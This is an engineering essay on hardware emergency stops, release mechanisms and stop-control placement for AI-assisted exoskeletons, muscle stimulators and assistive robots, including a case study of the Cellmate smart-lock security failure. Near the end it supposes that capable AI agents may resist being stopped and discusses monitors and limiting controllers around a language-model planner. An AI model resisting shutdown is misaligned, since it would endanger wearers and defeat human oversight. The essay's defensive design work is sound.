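Makers of leg exoskeletons have chosen opposite safe states for a power failure. In both the Indego and the Ekso, the knees lock and the hips swing freely, much as in a leg brace without motors (FDA, 2017). This is meant to let the user remain standing, according to Innolitics' *K143690 · Ekso Bionics, Inc*. For the ReWalk, by contrast, Innolitics' summary of its FDA file describes a "graceful sitting/collapse" when the wearer loses balance or the device loses power, and Innolitics' *K200032 · Re Walk Robotics, Ltd* lists the same feature for a 2020 version.

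Locked knees suit a wearer who is steady on crutches and has help nearby. The wearer does not drop and does not need a chair, but they cannot sit down until the knees unlock, and if they faint, they topple from full height. A power failure in mid-step is also a problem because one knee is bent at that moment. Lowering the wearer removes most of the height from a possible fall and takes the weight off the legs. However, it requires a clear space to land in, and on stairs it could cause a fall.

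The Indego also detects a fall in progress and moves the wearer into a position that reduces the risk of injury, a feature the Ekso lacked in 2017. This protection depends on sensors, software and powered motors, so it cannot help once power is lost, and an unconditional stop should not rely on it.

Stairs remain the hardest case. FDA (2023) cleared a stair mode for the ReWalk after the company surveyed 47 European users who had climbed or descended 18,038 steps between them. From 2015 to May 2022, the company recorded three stair-related adverse events among all its European users. It attributed them to the wrong choice of mode, failure to follow the instructions, and a short handle at the top step. The count is low, but it comes from the company's own customer database, which misses anything users did not report. A certified companion has to be present and is in effect part of the safe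 state.

### A leg exoskeleton that lowers the wearer

Suppose a wearer weighing 70 kg stands in a 12 kg exoskeleton and presses stop. Sitting down lowers their centre of mass by about 40 cm, which releases roughly

82 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.4 m ≈ 320 joules

If the knees gave way, the wearer could hit the seat at up to 2.8 metres per second, the speed reached in a 40 cm free fall. Spreading the descent over three seconds lowers the average speed to about 13 cm per second. Each knee then has to absorb a little over 50 watts, which it can turn into heat.

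They can do this without a battery. When the wearer's weight turns a motor whose terminals are connected through a resistor, the motor works as a generator, and the current it produces opposes the turning. A hydraulic damper has a similar effect. In the simplest case, the resisting torque is

*τ* = *c* × *ω*

where *ω* is the speed at which the knee bends and *c* is the strength of the damping. The knee settles at the speed where this torque balances the pull of gravity. If gravity exerts 80 newton-metres on each knee and *c* is 160 newton-metre-seconds per radian, the knee bends at 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, per second. A 90-degree bend takes about three seconds.

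Gravity bends the knees more strongly as the hips move further behind them. With constant damping, the descent speeds up until landing, so the damping should increase as the knees bend. When the legs are straight, gravity barely bends the knees, so a weak spring may have to start the movement. The wearer also needs a seat behind them and crutches for balance. Without a seat, the descent continues towards the floor and takes longer.

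The purely passive version is a category 0 stop. Motor power ends at once, and the dampers do the rest. A maker may find that this is not enough, perhaps because the hips also have to bend to keep the trunk over the feet. A fixed hardware sequence can then do the lowering under power:

1. The stop button disconnects the main computer from the motors, and a separate circuit drives the joints at one slow, preset speed.
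2. A switch cuts motor power when the knees reach the sitting position, or a timer cuts it after four seconds if that comes first.
3. The dampers slow any movement that remains. They also take over if the battery is flat or the powered sequence fails.

This is a category 1 stop. Motor power ends when the wearer reaches the sitting position or after four seconds, whichever comes first. The four-second limit is only an example, and the actual limit would have to come from tests.

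This stop is still unconditional as long as nothing can block the request. The button must not wait for confirmation, a posture check or a minimum battery level. The timer must be hardware that keeps running even if the main computer crashes, and pressing the button again must not restart it, or a frightened wearer who keeps pressing would keep the motors on. The language model has no part in deciding whether or how to stop. In the definition from the first section, *T*, the time limit for reaching the safe level, becomes four seconds instead of a fraction of a second, and the wearer should know this before putting the device on.

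The powered sequence has a serious disadvantage because it uses the same motors that may have just malfunctioned. If a broken motor drive is forcing the knee the wrong way, four more seconds of power could do real damage. Passive lowering avoids this, so it is the better choice wherever it works. It also suits more than one posture, since a seated wearer who presses the button feels almost nothing. If a maker needs the powered sequence, it should limit the torque during those four seconds to what the movement requires and give the wearer a second control that cuts power immediately.

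### Getting the body free

After a stop, the wearer is still inside the frame, and how they get out depends first on the joints. Some joints move freely without power, so the wearer or a helper can push the limb to a comfortable position. Motors with high gear reduction resist being pushed, and a worm gear may not move at all. Such a joint needs a clutch or a pin that disconnects it from the motor.

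A joint that has to hold a load without power needs a brake, and the brake needs a manual release. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, included a related requirement that people be able to move a robot's joints without drive power in an emergency, so that they can free someone who is trapped. ISO replaced that edition in 2025, and designers should work from the new one. On a robot that feeds people, the equivalent is a lever on the arm that lets a carer swing it aside. Releasing a brake can also let the arm drop onto the person underneath, so the arm should have a counterweight or spring, or the instructions should tell the helper to support it first.

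*Investigating the orthotic effect of a passive gravity-compensated exoskeletal device* describes an arm support for people with multiple sclerosis. The original design had no quick release, because rigid parts joined the wearer to the frame and Velcro straps held the arm. The redesigned version adds a separating joint at each of the two connections. Magnets hold two aluminium pins in each joint. In an emergency, a therapist pulls out the pins, and the shell around the arm comes away from the frame with the arm still inside. This is quicker than undoing the straps, which can wait until the person is out of danger.

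The magnets are a good choice because they need no power and give way to a firm pull. But the mechanism is for therapists, and freeing both connections means pulling four pins. A wearer who is alone would need a single handle that they can reach with either hand, since the device may be holding the other one. The fastening also has to open under tension, as a car's seat-belt buckle does. Many straps only come undone once somebody has slackened them.

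Khan and colleagues strapped only the hand and wrist and used open braces to support the rest of the arm, which made the device easier to put on. Fewer straps are also quicker to undo.

### How long removal takes

Taking off a leg exoskeleton generally takes minutes. In Wright and colleagues' trial, it took an average of 2 minutes and 7 seconds, ranging from 30 seconds to 7 minutes and 24 seconds. *Knowledge Gaps in Biophysical Changes After Powered Robotic Exoskeleton Walking* reports an average of 2 minutes and 44 seconds from another study, in which 84% of participants could put on and remove the device by themselves. The review also mentions a proposed limit of five minutes for putting on or taking off a device in everyday use. Smaller devices come off much faster. Participants in *Evaluating Range of Motion of Two Prominent Neck Support Devices* took off a neck exoskeleton in about 8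 seconds and a neck collar in under 6.

All these times are for routine removal. Emergency removal could be faster, because nobody would worry about damaging the straps, or slower, because the wearer might be lying on the floor with a leg twisted underneath. If a maker promised release from a leg exoskeleton within 30 seconds, only the fastest removal in Wright and colleagues' trial would have been fast enough. A five-minute limit makes sense for convenience but is much too long for an emergency.

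A battery fire is one such emergency. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ReWalk* (2021) records two complaints, one from the United States and one from Germany, that the battery pack at the waist had caught fire while charging. The company told owners not to charge the batteries while wearing the device. If the pack caught fire on a wearer, even two minutes would be too long, and a stop button would not help.

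Makers currently deal with removal through training and a support person, as FDA's file on the Indego shows. Before using the device at home, a wearer has to practise taking it off until they need no more than minimal help, and a trained support person has to be present. The training is worthwhile, but the wearer still depends on another person to get out. A quick-release fastening would help the wearer even if the support person were out of the room.

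### The Cellmate: a lock without a key

The best-known release failure in a consumer product involved the Cellmate, a chastity cage for men made by the Chinese company Qiui. It is a tube that locks onto a ring around the base of the genitals, and the wearer can let someone else control the lock through a phone app. To open it, the app requests an unlock command from Qiui's server and passes it to the lock by Bluetooth, and a small motor then withdraws the locking pin. The device has no key or mechanical override.

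Lomas (2020), in *Smart male chastity lock cock-up*, reported that the lock's server did not check who was sending it requests. Anyone with a user's six-digit "friend code" could obtain the user's name, phone number, location and password, along with a longer code that identified the account. With the longer code, they could change who had permission to open the user's lock. An attacker could quickly have done this to every user and locked them all in.

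Researchers who find a leak like this normally ask the company to take the server offline until the leak is fixed. Taking Qiui's server offline would have trapped everyone wearing the device at the time, the same harm an attacker could have caused.

Lomas and colleagues at the security firm Pen Test Partners contacted Qiui on 20 April 2020. In June, the company released an updated app that mostly fixed the missing checks but left the old, insecure interface running. It later told a journalist it had only $50,000, and it missed further deadlines. One British retailer withdrew the product. The researchers went public on 6 October, partly because others had independently found problems with the product. In January 2021, after Qiui's European distributor sent them test reports, the researchers added a note that the company said it had resolved the issues.

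A trapped wearer had several ways out, none of them good. Lomas suggested an angle grinder or, preferably, a hospital emergency department. The wearer could also prise out the glued-in circuit board and run the motor directly from two AA batteries. Qiui recommended breaking the cap open with a screwdriver and published a video of the method. This is a poor way to release a device because it puts a sharp tool next to the body. *Stuck in your smart chastity device?* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2020) reports that Lomas doubted a wearer could get the screwdriver to the necessary angle, and that a colleague called the idea "very unwise".

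An attacker exploited the weakness to take over accounts and demanded 0.02 bitcoin, then worth about $750, to unlock each device. One victim told Vice that he could not open his cage but fortunately wasn't wearing it (*Your Cock Is Mine Now*). WatchGuard's *ChastityLock* lists three known victims and describes it as uncertain whether the attacker locked anyone in. A story about a man who cut himself free with bolt cutters is false. Vice published it in *We Spoke to a Guy Who Got His Dick Locked* (2021) and later added that an Australian comedian had made it up.

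The documented harm was extortion and leaked data, with no confirmed injury. The design was still indefensible, because release depended on a phone, an account, a server, a battery and another person's permission, and losing any one of them could leave the wearer stuck. Qiui's chief executive, Jake Guo, argued that a traditional steel cage is riskier, since a wearer who loses the key needs a grinder or bolt cutters. He is right that keys get lost, but a spare key solves that problem, and a stranger can't disable it over the internet.

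Some buyers may want a lock that they can't open on impulse. A pull tab under a numbered seal would still let the wearer out within seconds, and the broken seal would show the partner that the wearer had used it. A clinic worried about patients opening an exoskeleton too casually could use the same arrangement.

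## Building a stop circuit that software cannot block

The Cellmate opened only when a phone, a server and a battery were all working. A stop circuit should do the opposite and let the device act on the body only while every part of the circuit is intact. Engineers do this with a loop of wire that carries a small current while the device runs. Pressing the stop button breaks the loop, which opens a relay and cuts power to the motors or electrodes without relying on software.

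### From the button to the motor

The contacts in a stop button are normally closed, meaning they touch until somebody presses the button. They should also have direct opening action. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), the current standard for electrical emergency stop buttons, defines this as the button's movement separating the contacts directly, through rigid parts and without relying on springs.

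Rigid parts matter because contacts can weld. A surge of current melts a little metal where they touch, and a spring may be too weak to pull them apart afterwards. With direct opening, the force of the user's hand breaks the weld. Omron's *What Is A Direct Opening Mechanism (Forcibly Opened Contacts)?* describes the test, in which a force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, holds the contacts together, and they must still separate when someone presses with the force the maker specifies. A user who cannot press that hard loses this protection, so a designer should check the specified force before choosing a button for people with weak hands.

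The button also has to stay pressed. The IEC standard covers only buttons with a latch, which holds the contacts open until someone resets the button by a separate action such as turning or pulling it. Some buttons have a trigger mechanism that makes them latch at the point where the contacts open. This is worth having on a wearable, because a weak or glancing press might otherwise stop the device only for a moment.

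If a chair leg crushes the cable of a single-loop stop circuit and the two wires inside touch, current can bypass the button. Stop circuits for serious hazards therefore usually have two loops, called channels, each with its own contact in the button. Either channel can stop the device alone.

Both channels lead to a safety relay, a unit that contains two relays. An electromagnet holds each relay closed while its loop carries current, and a spring opens it when the current stops. The output contacts of the two relays are in series, so either relay can cut the power, even if the other's output contact has welded shut. Each relay also has a monitoring contact with a rigid link to its output contact. If the output contact welds shut, the monitoring contact cannot close, so the unit will not reset and the device cannot start again. Siemens calls these linked contacts "positively driven" and cites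 an annex of IEC 60947-5-1 as the source.

Many modern safety relays contain microprocessors. They typically have two that check each other, which makes them far better than a hobby controller, but they still run firmware. A purely electromechanical relay has no firmware, so it passes the crossing-out test without further justification.

In an exoskeleton, the safety relay acts on the motor drive. A brushless motor keeps turning only while transistors in the drive switch current between its windings in the right order, thousands of times a second. Safe torque off (STO), a function in the drive standard IEC 61800-5-2, stops this switching. In SEW-EURODRIVE's *STO safety concept*, the safety relay removes a 24-volt signal from the drive's STO input, and two internal channels then block the pulses to the transistors. *Safe torque off function*, a section of a drive manual, describes the same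 result as removing the transistors' control voltage. Because STO works in hardware, it overrides the drive's software, according to the trade site Motion Control Tips. The drive manual's safety figures apply only if the installer uses both STO channels, so they don't apply if one wire joins the two inputs.

Drives often have an ordinary "inhibit" input too, but connecting the stop button to it is risky. ADVANCED Motion Controls' *Safe Torque Off (STO)* warns that a brief logic glitch or poor grounding could then let the motor start again. The company sells drives with STO, but the warning is sound. Its claim that STO physically disconnects the motor is more doubtful, because SEW-EURODRIVE presents STO as an alternative to disconnecting the drive from its supply, and Schneider Electric notes that voltage remains inside the drive.

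The difference matters little for a brushless motor. Even if two transistors fail and conduct permanently, the motor can only jerk through part of a turn, because nothing is switching the current from one winding to the next. A motor with brushes runs on plain direct current, so the same fault could keep it turning. A muscle stimulator also lacks the brushless motor's protection, so it and the brushed motor both need contacts that physically break the current path.

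Safe torque off (STO) on its own gives a category 0 stop, in which the motor coasts. Schneider Electric advises extra measures where gravity acts on the load, because a holding brake takes a moment to engage after the motor loses torque. A freely falling arm drops about 5 cm in a tenth of a second. The damping resistor described for the sinking knees should connect through a relay contact that a spring closes when power is lost, so that the descent works without a battery or a decision by a controller.

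Releasing the latched button must only close the loops again. According to Schneider Electric's *STO*, the drive stays locked against restarting after a stop. The user should have to press a separate reset button and then start the device again. The reset button has to connect directly to the safety relay, because a controller that could operate the reset could also undo the stop. The reset should take effect when the user lets go of the button, so that a jammed button cannot restart the device.

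A second stop button, such as the experimenter's in the trial by Khan and colleagues, can go in the same loops. However, pressing a working switch can hide a fault in another switch on the same loop, so a tester should press each button separately and reset the circuit in between.

### The version for muscle stimulation

A muscle stimulator can have a simpler stop. Its current flows only if there is a complete path from the stimulator through one pad, the muscle and the other pad, and back. A switch that opens a lead therefore stops the current, whatever the stimulator is doing. The current is typically tens of milliamps, which is small enough for the stop button's own contacts to carry, so the stop needs no relay and no power.

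With several pairs of pads, a switch in one lead of each pair may not be enough. If the pairs share a return wire inside the stimulator, current can enter through one pair and leave through another. Opening both leads of every pair avoids this. For the 80 channels of the Teslasuit, that would take 160 contacts, so it is more practical to switch off the stimulator's power supply.

Cutting the power supply stops stimulation after a short delay, because the stimulator's capacitors can hold enough charge for a few more pulses. The maker has to measure how long these pulses continue and, if necessary, add a resistor to drain the charge. The cut also has to disconnect every power source, including any internal battery.

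Opening only the leads may give the wearer a jolt when they close again. Many stimulators hold the current constant by raising the voltage when the resistance goes up, so if the stimulator keeps running while the leads are open, its voltage may climb to the maximum. The best stop for a small sleeve therefore opens the leads and the supply together, so that the stimulator starts again from zero.

Even a plug can do much of this. The wearer can pull apart a connector in the cable at the chest with either hand, which disconnects every lead at once. The connector cannot weld shut, and it is cheap enough for a student prototype.

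### Broken wires, flat batteries and lost signals

Some stop buttons send a stop signal by closing a contact. If a wire to such a button breaks, the device keeps running normally, and nobody knows about the fault until someone tries to stop it. In a normally closed loop, the same break stops the device immediately, which may annoy the user but reveals the fault.

A flat battery also opens the relays, because the electromagnets need power to hold them closed against their springs. The stop therefore needs no charge to work. In normal use, two coils drawing a quarter of a watt each use 4 watt-hours in an eight-hour day, roughly a quarter of a phone battery. That drain is trivial for an exoskeleton but noticeable for a sleeve, where placing the contacts directly in the leads avoids it.

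A normally closed loop does not by itself protect against wires that touch. The two-pole signal that SEW-EURODRIVE describes helps because one channel can switch the positive side of the supply and the other the negative side. A short between the two cables then draws a heavy current, which should trip the supply and stop the device.

These safeguards cause more false stops. Every connector in a loop can shake loose, and a second loop roughly doubles the chances. A false stop is a nuisance for someone wearing a muscle-stimulation sleeve, but it means an unplanned descent for someone standing in a leg exoskeleton, so the safe state must be tolerable in everyday use as well as in an emergency. Frequent false stops also tempt people to bypass the button with wire. Good connectors and strain relief on the cables reduce both problems.

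A wireless stop has no wire to break, so it has to interrupt a radio signal instead. The handset sends a "keep running" message many times a second, and the device stops when the messages stop arriving. This happens when someone presses the button, but also when the handset's battery dies, the handset crashes or the signal is blocked. If the handset transmitted only when someone pressed the button, a dead battery, a crash or a blocked signal would disable the stop without warning.

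Suppose the handset sends a message every 50 milliseconds and the device stops after missing four in a row. A press then takes effect within about 200 milliseconds. If one message in 100 goes missing at random, a false stop occurs about once in two months of continuous use. Real losses come in bursts, for instance when the user's body blocks the signal, so false stops would be more frequent. Waiting for more missed messages would reduce false stops but slow every real one.

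Radio receivers nearly always run firmware, so a wireless stop cannot serve as the physical off switch. It can supplement the wearer's own control by letting a carer stop the device from across the room. However, someone in a hurry may grab a handset whose red button is not linked to any device. The 2026 edition of the IEC standard has a new annex on illuminated buttons that change colour to show whether they are active.

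### Performance levels

All these parts can fail. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades a safety function by how often it fails dangerously. For a stop circuit, a dangerous failure is one that prevents it from stopping the device. The grades, called performance levels, run from a to e. The ranges in the table come from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, and the last column converts them into years of continuous operation.

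| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These long times are for a single device, and dangerous failures add up across all the devices a maker sells. If 10,000 people each use an exoskeleton for 500 hours a year, they accumulate 5 million hours of use. Between 0.5 and 5 of their stop circuits would fail dangerously each year at level d, and 15 to 50 at level b.

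The level applies to the whole chain, and the failure rates of its parts add up. If a button has 2 dangerous failures per 100 million hours, a safety relay has 1 and a drive has 5, the total is 8, which is level e. If the maker chooses a cheaper drive with 50, the total rises to 53 and the circuit drops to level d, no matter how reliable the button is.

The circuit's structure also limits the level it can reach. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains the standard's categories, which are unrelated to the stop categories. A single channel without any testing can reach at most level b with ordinary parts and level c with "well-tried" parts. Level e requires a structure, usually two channels, in which no single fault disables the function. Microprocessors do not generally count as well-tried, so a stop that runs on one unmonitored microcontroller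 gets no higher than b, even if its code has no bugs.

For parts that wear out with use, makers give a figure called B10d, the number of operations by which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously. The mean time to dangerous failure, MTTFd, follows from it:

MTTFd = B10d / (0.1 × operations per year)

The 0.1 is the 10% in the definition of B10d. For example, if a button has a B10d of 100,000 and the user presses it ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year, its MTTFd is 100,000 / (0.1 × 3,650), or about 274 years. This means that roughly four in 1,000 such buttons would fail dangerously each year, not that any one button would last 274 years.

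If a relay with the same B10d also switched the current for every movement, as the relays in Human Operator do, its MTTFd would be 2.7 years at 1,000 operations a day. Hauke and colleagues report that, under the standard, an MTTFd of less than three years is unsuitable for a safety function. A stop should therefore have its own relay, which opens only when someone stops the device.

### When both channels fail together

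A user is less interested in failures per hour than in whether the next press will work. Suppose each channel fails on a press with probability 0.001. If the channels are independent, both fail with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that 2% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. Writing *p* for the 0.001 and *β* for the 2%, the probability of a missed stop is

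*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.00002 + 0.00000096 ≈ 0.000021

or about 2.1 in 100,000. The shared causes account for 95% of it.

For 10,000 people who each press stop once a week, that makes about 11 missed stops a year. A single channel would miss 520 a year, and two truly independent channels would miss one every two years. Adding a third identical channel would hardly reduce the 11, because the shared causes would probably disable it too, so removing a shared cause would help much more.

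The 2% is an assumption. ISO 13849-1 lists eight precautions worth 100 points in total, and designs that rely on a second channel or on testing must score at least 65. According to Hauke and colleagues, the standard's simplified method equates 65 points with 2%, but without a detailed analysis the true value is at best an estimate. Using different technologies in the two channels earns 20 points, but a maker can reach 65 without it by protecting against electromagnetic interference, overload and harsh conditions and by using separate cables. Two identical channels could therefore pass even if they share a hidden flaw.

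Hauke and colleagues add that at 10% or more, shared causes wipe out almost all the benefit of a second channel. This slightly overstates the loss in the example above, where 10% gives one missed stop in 10,000 presses. That is ten times better than a single channel, though two independent channels would be a thousand times better than one.

"Unconditional" describes the stop circuit's design, which an engineer can check on the circuit diagram. Even with an unconditional design, the next press may fail, because springs break and contacts weld. A maker should state both that the design is unconditional and how likely it is to fail, and should be suspicious of any design that supposedly has no chance of failing.

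The chance that a press fails depends on the channel's hourly failure rate and how often it is tested. If a channel fails dangerously at a rate of *λ* per hour and is tested every *T* hours, a fault has lasted half an interval on average when a test finds it. For short intervals, the chance that the channel is broken at any given moment is therefore about *λT*/2. With one dangerous failure per million hours and a test every 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks), this gives the 0.001 in the example. With a daily test, it would be 0.000012.

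The per-press calculation should not be presented as a performance level. Per-press figures are normally used for "low demand mode", in which a safety function operates at most once a year, and ANSI's *ISO 13849-1:2023* notes that the standard does not apply to that mode. A wearer who stops the device at the end of every session uses the stop function much too often for low demand mode to apply.

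Ending every session with the stop button is also the easiest way to test it. A relay that cannot open usually shows the fault only when someone uses it, and the safety relay then detects the fault at the next reset. Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025), in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, call for testing relays in two-channel circuits at least once a month at level e and once a year at level d. They warn that people often neglect manual tests because of time pressure or convenience, and suggest that the control system monitor the interval, warn the user when a test is overdue, and eventually shut down safely. On a wearable, refusing to start the next session would be better than stopping the current one.

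### What makes channels fail together

The processor is the first place to look for shared causes of failure. A crash or a faulty clock disables both stop routines if they run on one chip, and two chips with the same firmware share its bugs. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, draws on experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main shared-cause concern is software faults that exist in every identical copy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise notes that duplicating a computer leaves it vulnerable to design errors. The established defence is to build the channels differently, for example by using a contact that cuts the supply alongside an STO input that blocks the pulses.

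Even if losing power stops the device, a shared battery can prevent the user from stopping or releasing it. A brake or latch that needs power to open will stay shut when the battery is flat. A voltage spike, perhaps from a faulty charger, may damage the electronics in both channels at once. A connected charger may also keep supplying power, so that opening the battery lead no longer switches the device off.

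If a stop button signals a microcontroller, which then opens a relay, the stop depends on the microcontroller. This arrangement is easy to mistake for a hardware stop because the relay clicks and has real contacts. The fix is often to move a wire so that the button directly interrupts the current to the relay's coil. The firmware can keep its own switch in series with the button, which lets it open the relay but not hold it closed when the user presses stop.

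A surge can weld the contacts of both relays at once, because the relays are in series and carry the same current. A fuse limits the surge. Blocking the drive's pulses a few milliseconds before the relays open also helps, because the contacts then separate with little current flowing. Both channels can also fail at the button. In many designs, its contacts sit in a block clipped to the back, and if the block comes off, pressing the button leaves both channels closed.

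The worst case is a red button that only sends a message, by cable or radio. It looks the same as a real stop from the outside, but the circuit diagram shows that its wire ends at a data input instead of running through the relay coils or the power path.

### Watchdogs and limiting controllers

Makers sometimes offer a watchdog timer, or a second controller that limits the AI's commands, as a substitute for a hardware cut. Both are valuable, but they handle different failures than a hardware cut does.

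| Safeguard | What sets it off | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cut | The user, or a break in the loop | Harm that happens before the user can react |
| Watchdog timer | A program that has stopped running | A running program that gives wrong commands |
| Limiting controller | A command or position near a fixed limit | An unwanted movement within the limits |

A watchdog cuts the power unless the main program resets it at regular intervals, for example every 20 milliseconds. If the program freezes, the resets end and the device stops without anyone pressing a button. This would help protect the wearer of Ma and colleagues' elbow exoskeleton if its computer froze. The watchdog should be separate from the processor it monitors. When the two share a chip, Hauke and colleagues accept the watchdog as independent test equipment only if the chip keeps them properly apart. Even a separate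 watchdog detects only missed resets, so it will not stop a program that squeezes the user's hand against their will but keeps resetting the timer on time.

A limiting controller comes closer to preventing harm. Engineers often build it using the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as a capable controller whose safety nobody can guarantee, a simple controller that is safe, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. The architecture's original purpose was to try out new controllers on critical machines. In a wearable, the capable controller would be the language model and its planner, and the safe one might hold the joint still or lower the torque.

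*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tests its system on a wheeled robot following a path, first in simulation and then in reality. The system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults and when the capable controller had learned by imitation. But a person on a staircase is much harder to protect than a robot on a floor. The monitor has to recognise which situations the safe controller can still recover from, and for an exoskeleton that depends on the wearer's balance and strength, which sensors measure poorly.

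This arrangement can also let a maker replace the AI without redoing the safety argument, which is attractive because new language models appear every few months. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) finds that this holds only under certain conditions, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. Until a maker has shown that its design meets the conditions, it should retest the limiter with every new model.

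The case for including a limiter is still strong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that testing and proofs before release cannot cover everything a learned system will encounter, so something has to enforce the limits during use. A wearer also needs a second or so to find and press the button, and the limiter has to keep the device harmless until then.

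But the limiter also runs software, and a proof that its program is correct does not rule out a damaged processor or a wrong sensor reading. The user's off switch therefore has to cut the power directly, at a point after the limiter.

Capable AI agents may resist being stopped, which is another reason to keep the stop circuit independent of them. Separation also makes the safety case easier. Hauke and colleagues' 2025 edition summarises ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. If the AI is separate enough to have no effect on the safety function, engineers can apply the existing safety standards, whatever kind of AI it is. If the AI is part of the safety function and those standards cannot cover it even with additional methods, there is no known way to reduce the risk adequately, according to the technical report.

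A mechanical stop can limit movement without a controller. Khan and colleagues capped the motor current and set limits in software, but they also fitted the wrist joint with mechanical stops adjusted to each participant's range of movement. If a stop is strong enough to withstand the motor's full torque, it prevents the device from bending the wrist too far even when every electronic safeguard has failed.

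## Placing the stop control within reach, including for users who cannot move

A stop circuit is no use to someone who cannot reach its button. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* describes a home study in which a robot wiped the face of a man who cannot use his hands and brought him a drink. The physical stop button was on the robot's head, where a researcher or caregiver could press it.

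The 12-day study took place in the home of a 39-year-old man who had injured his spinal cord 19 years earlier. On each forearm he wore a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes, which picked up faint muscle signals when he attempted a gesture, even if his hand did not move. Software turned the gestures into robot movements. The researchers adjusted the system for five days and then kept its basic set-up fixed for seven. A second man, aged 74, provided muscle recordings but did not use the robot at home, so the study's findings on daily use come from one person.

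A steering error once brought the robot's arm and wrist into contact with the man's torso. He was not injured. The robot's motors have current limits that stop a joint when it meets too much resistance, and the researchers consider these limits cautious enough to keep the physical risk low. The collision monitor covered only the robot's base, so the man had to avoid contact with the arm himself by watching it on camera. His earlier injury had also taken away sensation, so he probably couldn't feel how hard the arm was pressing. If the current limits had failed, he would have depended on a gesture, a voice command or a researcher reaching the button to stop the robot.

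That is acceptable when a researcher is in the room, but a user who is alone with the robot needs a control they can operate themselves.

### Choosing the place and the movement

The user has to be able to operate the control while the device is doing what they want to stop, so the control should use a part of the body that the device neither moves nor blocks. If a muscle-stimulation sleeve moves the right arm, the button should be within reach of the left hand. If an exoskeleton moves both arms, the control could go beside a knee or behind the head. A robot that holds a straw or spoon at the user's mouth gets in the way of a chin switch and makes speech harder at the time the user may need to stop it.

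Designers should check the user's reach in every position the device might leave them in, including on the floor after a fall. A button on a wheelchair's armrest is out of reach once the user is in bed. A second button beside the bed, in the same stop loops, solves this.

For a user with paralysis, the designer first has to find out which movements are reliable. In the home study, the younger man attempted 23 gestures, and the researchers chose five, counting rest as one. With all five on the right hand, the software's precision was 76.6%. After the researchers cut the right hand's set to three, the software's accuracy was 98%. The designer should reserve the user's most reliable movement for the stop control, even if that leaves fewer movements for steering.

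The movement also has to work when the user is tired or the equipment has shifted. After a night without sleep, the man appeared to miss several cues to make a gesture. The researchers typically had to retrain the software twice a day, most often because a sleeve had shifted. A mechanical switch needs no retraining, but someone still has to check that it is in the right place.

The table lists the main options. The times are rough estimates for a practised user and exclude the time needed to notice a problem.

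| Control | What the user must be able to do | Time to operate | What can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button at the hand or elbow | Move that arm a little | 0.1–0.3 s if touching it, about 1 s if reaching | The device holds the arm; a spasm |
| Head switch in the headrest | Turn or press the head | 0.2–0.5 s | The user slides down in the seat |
| Chin switch | Move the neck or jaw | 0.2–0.5 s | A neck brace; a cup or spoon in the way |
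| Sip-and-puff tube | Control the breath and close the lips | 0.3–0.5 s | A blocked tube; eating or coughing |
| Muscle-signal switch | Tense one muscle, even without visible movement | 0.2–0.5 s | A shifted sensor; fatigue; interference from muscle stimulation |
| Eye switch | Blink deliberately or hold a gaze | 0.5–1 s | Glare; a camera out of position |
| Voice | Speak clearly enough | 1–2 s | Noise; a full mouth; a dead microphone |
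| Caregiver's switch | Get the caregiver's attention | 1 s to several minutes | The caregiver is busy, asleep or out |

Head, chin and elbow switches can serve as physical exits because they can open a contact in the stop loop directly. A sip-and-puff switch can too, if the user's breath moves a diaphragm that opens the contact. Most switches sold for operating computers close a contact when pressed, so the designer has to choose a version that opens one.

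Eye and voice controls nearly always need software. A muscle switch can work without software if an analogue circuit opens a relay when the muscle signal exceeds a set strength. The relay must also open when the circuit loses power, or a flat battery would disable the stop.

### Distance travelled during the delay

A device that moves at speed *v* travels

*d* = *v* × *t*

during a delay of *t*. A wheelchair moving at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, travels 2.25 metres while the user gives a 1.5-second voice command. During a switch action of 0.1 seconds it travels 15 centimetres. Braking evenly to a halt in one second adds 75 centimetres in both cases, for totals of 3 metres and 90 centimetres. The longer distance could take the user across a pavement and into the road.

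Speaking the command takes up much of the delay in a voice stop, so even a detector as fast as VoiceGuard's shortens the delay only a little. Lowering the device's speed reduces how far it travels before stopping, whichever control the user has. At 0.5 metres per second, the wheelchair would travel 75 centimetres during the same voice command.

### Controls that stop the device when the user lets go

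A hold-to-run control lets the device move only while the user keeps pressing it. Letting go stops the device, and so does fainting or dropping the control. The user does not have to find a button in an emergency, because their hand is already on the control. If the control holds a contact in the stop loop closed, it needs no software to stop the device.

The home study used a software version of this idea. When the robot drove itself between rooms, it followed the planned route only while the man kept making a steering gesture, and it stopped if he relaxed. This relies on a program to detect that he has relaxed, so if the program wrongly continued to report the gesture, the robot would keep moving. Holding a command for more than three seconds also doubled the robot's driving and arm speeds, which makes a late stop more dangerous.

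Muscle stimulation that closes the wearer's fingers can also keep them closed around a hold-to-run switch, so the wearer can't let go to stop the device. The switch therefore has to go in a hand that the device cannot stimulate. Spasms and fright can also make people grip harder, so industrial robots often have a three-position switch that allows movement only when pressed halfway. Either letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot.

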